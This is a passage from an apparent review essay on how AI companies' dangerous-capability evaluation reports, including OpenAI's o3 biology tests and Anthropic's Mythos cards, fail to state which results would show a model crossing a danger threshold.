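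METR (2026) was just as cautious in its review of Mythos 5.2, saying it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR based this on API access and some information from Anthropic, which had a chance to edit the text before METR approved it.

### Whether the reports support their conclusions

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes a simpler complaint than Barnett and Thiergart's. It says that companies publish results that often look strong, then call the model safe without explaining how the results show that. In 2025, OpenAI reported four biology tests of its model o3. The model did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three, yet OpenAI concluded that o3 hadn't reached the danger threshold and didn't say what result would have led to a different conclusion. Google DeepMind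 reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the model with people.

Anthropic received similar criticism over Claude Sonnet 4. The company repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this is poor evidence of safety because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might have dangerous abilities. The later comparison between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 is better in this respect, because Anthropic had judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold.

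One commenter on the essay partly defended the companies, arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or continual learning, so a model can beat experts on them and still be much less useful in real work. On that view, a very high bar for danger is reasonable. The commenter still thought Anthropic should explain its reasoning better.

The June card partly answers the complaint, since it sets out the strongest evidence on each side and names the weaknesses that decided the matter. But it doesn't specify how much better the model's ideas or judgement would have to be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raises the same problem about the November card. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably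 hasn't crossed CB-2, but asks what higher number would have shown that it had, and doubts that this method will give warning before a model crosses it.

The commenter's defence doesn't answer that question. If tests overstate what a model can do in practice, a developer has a reason to choose a higher threshold, but it can still say in advance which result would cross it.
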